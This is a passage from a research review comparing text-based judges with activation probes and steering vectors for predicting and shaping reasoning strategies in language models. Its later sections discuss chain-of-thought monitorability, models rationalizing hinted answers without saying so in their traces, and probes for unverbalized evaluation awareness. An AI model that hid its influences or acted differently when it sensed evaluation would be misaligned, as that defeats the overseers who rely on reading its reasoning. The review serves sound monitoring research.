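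The SAE learns its directions without labels, but people still choose which ones to use, so the method can't find a strategy that nobody has listed. One researcher spent three to four hours reading 100 of Qwen3-8B's traces, collecting 50 passages for each strategy and choosing keywords from the 20 most frequent words. When the team asked three language models for keywords for problem understanding, each model's list included at least three of the researcher's five, so the choice doesn't depend much on who makes it.

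### Which method worked best?

The test used 200 traces from AIME-24 and AIME-25 and 200 from GPQA. Three judge models voted on whether the target strategy appeared more often than in the continuation without steering. These are the shares of cases in which it did, averaged over the five strategies and two models:

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logit boosting | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserted instructions | 0.43 | 0.51 |
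| Contrast vectors | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE features | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The averages don't show the large differences between strategies. For hypothesis reasoning, inserted instructions beat contrast vectors with both models on both benchmarks, and came within two to four points of SAE features on AIME. Instructions did worst at backtracking and verification, where they increased the strategy's use in only 12% to 35% of cases. On AIME, an instruction made Qwen3-8B backtrack more in 12% of cases, compared with 78% for the SAE feature. SAE features didn't always clearly beat contrast vectors. The two tied at 90% for planning with the Llama model on GPQA, and were a point apart for backtracking with Qwen3-8B.

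Steering counts as a success here if the judges count more instances of the strategy, even if the model only goes from two checks to three. A success rate of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that the model adopted the strategy in 76% of cases. Any change to a continuation will also sometimes raise the count by chance. Steering with random directions would show how often this happens, but Fang and colleagues don't report this control.

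In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-14B between deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of an observation). They compared the targeted direction with 20 random ones, and five of the random directions did at least as well.

Judge errors probably don't explain the ranking. The judges agreed with people 82% of the time. GPT-4o had helped select the SAE features, so the team repeated the analysis without it and required the other two judges to agree. On AIME, the shares fell only slightly, to 0.40 for inserted instructions, 0.58 for contrast vectors and 0.72 for SAE features.

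A more serious concern is that Fang and colleagues chose the best of many candidates for SAE-Steering in a trial that closely resembled the final test, but describe no such trial for the other methods. A fairer comparison would involve writing several dozen versions of each instruction, trying them on the same 50 traces and keeping the best.

The team argues that the SAE features represent strategies, not just keywords, because logit boosting did much worse. In one example, boosting the word "another" made the model write "let me check m=another value" and keep testing values, while the SAE feature led it to look for "another approach". But the main experiments steer the last layer, where a direction can only change the scores for the next token. SAE-Steering is therefore also a kind of logit boosting, with learned adjustments to the whole vocabulary instead of a short list of words.

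As with RISE, the steering effect is weak evidence that the directions represent strategies. The team's tests on other layers of Qwen3-8B are more informative. Steering worked about equally well from layer 20 onwards, and directions added there can also affect later layers.

Subtracting a direction can suppress a strategy. On AIME-24, subtracting the verification direction reduced the Llama model's verifications from 13 to 9 per response and its response length from 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem in 30.

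### Correcting wrong answers

Fang and colleagues also tested whether steering can correct a failed attempt. They sampled eight responses to each problem and kept only the wrong ones. They added "wait" to the end of the reasoning so that the model would continue, and steered the continuation.

A small network called the strategy router chose the direction from a set of 15, three for each strategy. To train it, the team took wrong answers to other maths problems, steered the model with each direction eight times, and recorded how often this led to a correct answer. One wrong answer can therefore require 120 new continuations. The router learns which strategies succeed when the model is steered to use them, unlike Lee and colleagues' classifiers, which learned from correct responses alone.

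The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each method corrected:

| Model | Benchmark | "Wait" only | Contrast vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama | MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| Distilled Llama | AIME-25 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Distilled Llama | GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME-25 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

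SAE-Steering corrected more errors in every row of the table, but never more than a third of them. Its average advantage over adding "wait" alone is 7 percentage points. These points are a share of the wrong answers, not of all answers, so the abstract's phrase "7% absolute accuracy improvement" is easy to misread.

The effect on overall accuracy is much smaller. The Llama model got 495 of its 4,000 MATH-500 responses wrong, so correcting another 12% of them adds about 59 correct responses, or 1.5% of the total. Qwen3-8B got 141 wrong, so the 6-point advantage on that model amounts to about 8 responses, or 0.2%. Both figures apply only if somebody can tell which answers are wrong and retry only those, as in Lee and colleagues' retries.

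The comparison with "wait" also combines the effects of the router and the steering. Choosing among the 15 directions at random would separate them.

### Predicting whether a response will be safe

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) make the most thorough comparison of the two methods for prediction in their paper *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models and tried to predict from the trace whether the final response would be safe. This is hard to judge from the text because a model can write in its trace that a request is illegal and then fulfil it.

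The probe was linear and read the activations at the end of the trace. The text-based methods included GPT-4.1, ModernBERT (a small language model that the team trained on the same task) and classifiers that detect harmful text. This table compares the probe with the best text-based result in each column, using a benchmark of harmful requests called StrongReject:

| Model | F1, text | F1, probe | PR-AUC, text | PR-AUC, probe |
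|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

F1 depends on the threshold a classifier uses to separate safe from unsafe, while PR-AUC summarises its performance across all thresholds. The probe has the better F1 for every model, but its PR-AUC is slightly lower for one distilled R1 model and clearly lower for the other. Chan and colleagues conclude that activations are more reliable than text. The evidence is strong for two of the s1.1 models and mixed for the rest.

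The classifiers for harmful text were also at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them to predict a response from a trace. ModernBERT had that training but usually scored even lower. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 also scored lower than the probe, even with 100 labelled examples in its prompt.

The probe also beat the seven graduate students who took part in the smaller test. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not. Interviews afterwards revealed that they had relied on misleading cues such as the length of the trace.

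The probe worked before the trace was complete. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the trace to 75–80 with all of it. Probes trained on complete traces predicted later outcomes better than probes trained to look ahead, perhaps because the early part of a trace often determines whether the model will comply.

### Predicting from the question alone

Before a model has written anything, a text-based method can use only the question, while a probe can also use the model's activations from processing it. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used activations recorded just before the first reasoning token to predict how many reasoning tokens a model would generate. On problems from MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 for QwQ and several distilled R1 models.

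They also subtracted the average activation on the easiest problems from the average on harder ones. Adding the resulting vector made the models reason for longer, and subtracting it made them stop sooner. The vector worked largely by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Activations have a practical advantage because a text classifier might predict the length of the reasoning equally well but couldn't be used to change it.

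Sheng and colleagues' main results include no predictor that reads only the question, so they don't show whether a text classifier could match the probe. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. In predicting how difficult people find competition problems, a classifier based on word frequencies reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.74, while probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. If models reason for longer on problems that people find hard, the wording of the question could account for much of Sheng and colleagues' result.

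Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted whether a model would answer correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, they varied how much effort the model put into reasoning and took a majority vote over five attempts. The last three columns show the AUC of each predictor, averaged over three sets of maths problems:

| Effort | Model's accuracy | Probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
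| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe did best at every effort level, but its advantage over word frequencies shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. One explanation is that more depends on the trace when a model reasons for longer. However, a probe with an extra layer scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't use. For the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-1.5B, though, question length predicted the correctness of single answers better than the linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

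*Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a word-frequency classifier for predicting whether a model will intervene or stay silent. The probes were modestly better before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. But the classifier read only the prompt, so the larger gap after reasoning mainly shows that the reasoning added information, which a classifier that read the written trace might also have found.

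*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a more even comparison by giving both methods the first step of the reasoning. A probe predicted failure with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for word frequencies. The probe's confidence interval is wide, from 0.634 to 0.840. The paper's subtitle describes the signal as "diagnostic, not causal", so predicting failure well does not necessarily provide a way to prevent it.

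### Is the information missing from the text?

When a probe beats a judge model, the text may lack the information, or the judge may have failed to use it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence on this question. It defines a step as important if removing it prevents the model from reaching the right answer. Probes identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same question and trace, reached at most 60%, where chance is 50%. Trained text classifiers scored in between.

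The team also had Gemini choose which steps to remove from a trace while keeping the answer correct. Gemini's choices left longer traces than removing steps in random order, for all five models on both benchmarks. Ranking steps by how strongly they influenced later ones inside the model beat random order in nine of the ten cases, usually by two to four percentage points.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a step's importance does not show in the text, but another of their experiments suggests that it does. They fed one model's trace to a different model and trained a probe on the second model's activations, and the probe predicted importance just as well. The second model had only the question and the written trace, so the text must contain the information. It seems easier to extract that information from a model's activations than by asking a judge.

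This experiment would be a useful control in other studies. If a probe works equally well on a different model that reads the same text, the probe's advantage comes from how it processes the text. If it works only on the model that wrote the trace, the trace is probably missing something.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how early different methods could identify the final answer of the full DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, probes could often identify the answer from the start, long before Gemini 2.5 Flash could find it in the trace. The gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer emerged more gradually. Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance, so the team used probes that learn how much weight to give each token in the trace.

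Gemini's task was harder in one respect, because it had to report whether the trace had indicated an answer and could reply "N/A". This was meant to discourage it from solving the question itself, which a strong model can easily do on much of MMLU. The gap therefore shows how long the reasoning model takes to write down its answer, rather than how well a reader could have guessed it.

Boppana and colleagues also found some support for labels based on text. Gemini labelled backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations in R1's MMLU traces. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% of steps in the other traces. The labels therefore reflect something about the model's confidence, but the abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence is too strong. There was also no consistent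 link between when a model reconsidered in writing and when the probe's prediction changed.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to detect answers that a model would not have given without a hint in the prompt. They ran every question with and without the hint, so they knew the right label without needing a judge. A probe on activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace. A probe on activations from the end of the reasoning did better, clearly so for two of the three models.

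The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano is a small model given only instructions. For two of the three kinds of hint, the team also left out traces that mentioned the hint, which are the easiest to catch by reading.

How much a reader can learn from a trace also depends on the task. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested this with hints too. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the final answer failed to match the reasoning in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others, so reading the trace helped. On ECQA's common-sense questions, the figures were 26% and 7%, and reading the trace gave no advantage. A plausible argument for a wrong answer is easier to write for a common-sense question than for an arithmetic problem.

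### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe can score well by detecting something other than the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues trained probes to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B, and reached 100% accuracy. But the questions for each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so the probes could have reached that score just by recognising the dataset.

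When Sahoo and colleagues removed information about the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to chance. This was almost inevitable because each kind of reasoning had its own dataset in this experiment. The result shows that the 100% accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning separately, but it can't show that the model lacks such representations.

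A probe trained on the CoT Encyclopedia's labels across several benchmarks could have the same problem. GPT-4o labelled most MATH-500 responses "inductive", so the probe could predict that label just by recognising MATH-500. Training and testing within one benchmark would avoid this. It would also allow a direct comparison, still missing, between a probe and a text classifier that predict the same strategy label from the same question.

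Probes may also fail on new material. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Across four benchmarks, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.661. Directions based on contrasting examples had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Access, cost and the role of judges

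Activation-based methods require the model's weights, so only OpenAI and Anthropic can use them on GPT and Claude. Labelling strategies in text requires full traces, which both companies also withhold. Outsiders can still put a strategy in a closed model's prompt, but they can't check the raw trace to see whether the model followed it.

A trained probe takes very little compute to run, and Chan and colleagues' probe needed only 100 examples to beat GPT-4.1. Steering also adds little time. On 100 GPQA questions, contrast vectors made Qwen3-8B 7.3% slower and SAE features made it 8.5% slower. Most of the work comes earlier, in training an SAE, collecting activations and trying out directions. A judge model needs no training, but it has to process every trace.

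Activation-based methods still need judge models unless a program can check the target, as with the length of a trace or the correctness of an answer. Fang and colleagues used judges to choose directions and to measure success, and Venhoff and colleagues used one to name their SAE's categories. Chan and colleagues got their safety labels from automated evaluators. If a judge labels text by a strategy's typical wording rather than by the strategy itself, a vector built from those labels will probably have the same error.

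Text-based methods cover a wider range of strategies than activation-based methods. A judge can label a whole trace as top-down, but it is unclear which token's activations a researcher should examine to find top-down reasoning. Most steering vectors for strategies therefore represent behaviours that happen at a particular point, such as backtracking.

| | Text-based methods | Activation-based methods |
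|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Full traces for labelling; only the prompt for instructions | The model's weights |
| Cost | A judge model reads every trace; simple classifiers are cheap | Probes and steering are cheap to run; SAEs and trials of directions are expensive |
| Who names the categories | People or a judge model | People or a judge model, through labels, keywords or descriptions of directions |
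| Breadth of strategy | Anything a judge can describe, including habits of a whole trace | Mostly behaviours at one point in a trace, and reasoning length |
| Evidence on prediction | Often weaker for safety, errors and important steps | Often stronger for the same targets, but little tested on strategies |
| Evidence on steering | Inserted instructions strengthened the strategy in 43% of AIME cases and 51% of GPQA cases | Contrast vectors did so in 62% and 72%, and SAE features in 76% and 87% |
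| Main failure | The trace omits an influence, or the judge misreads it | The probe or vector picks up wording or task format instead of strategy |
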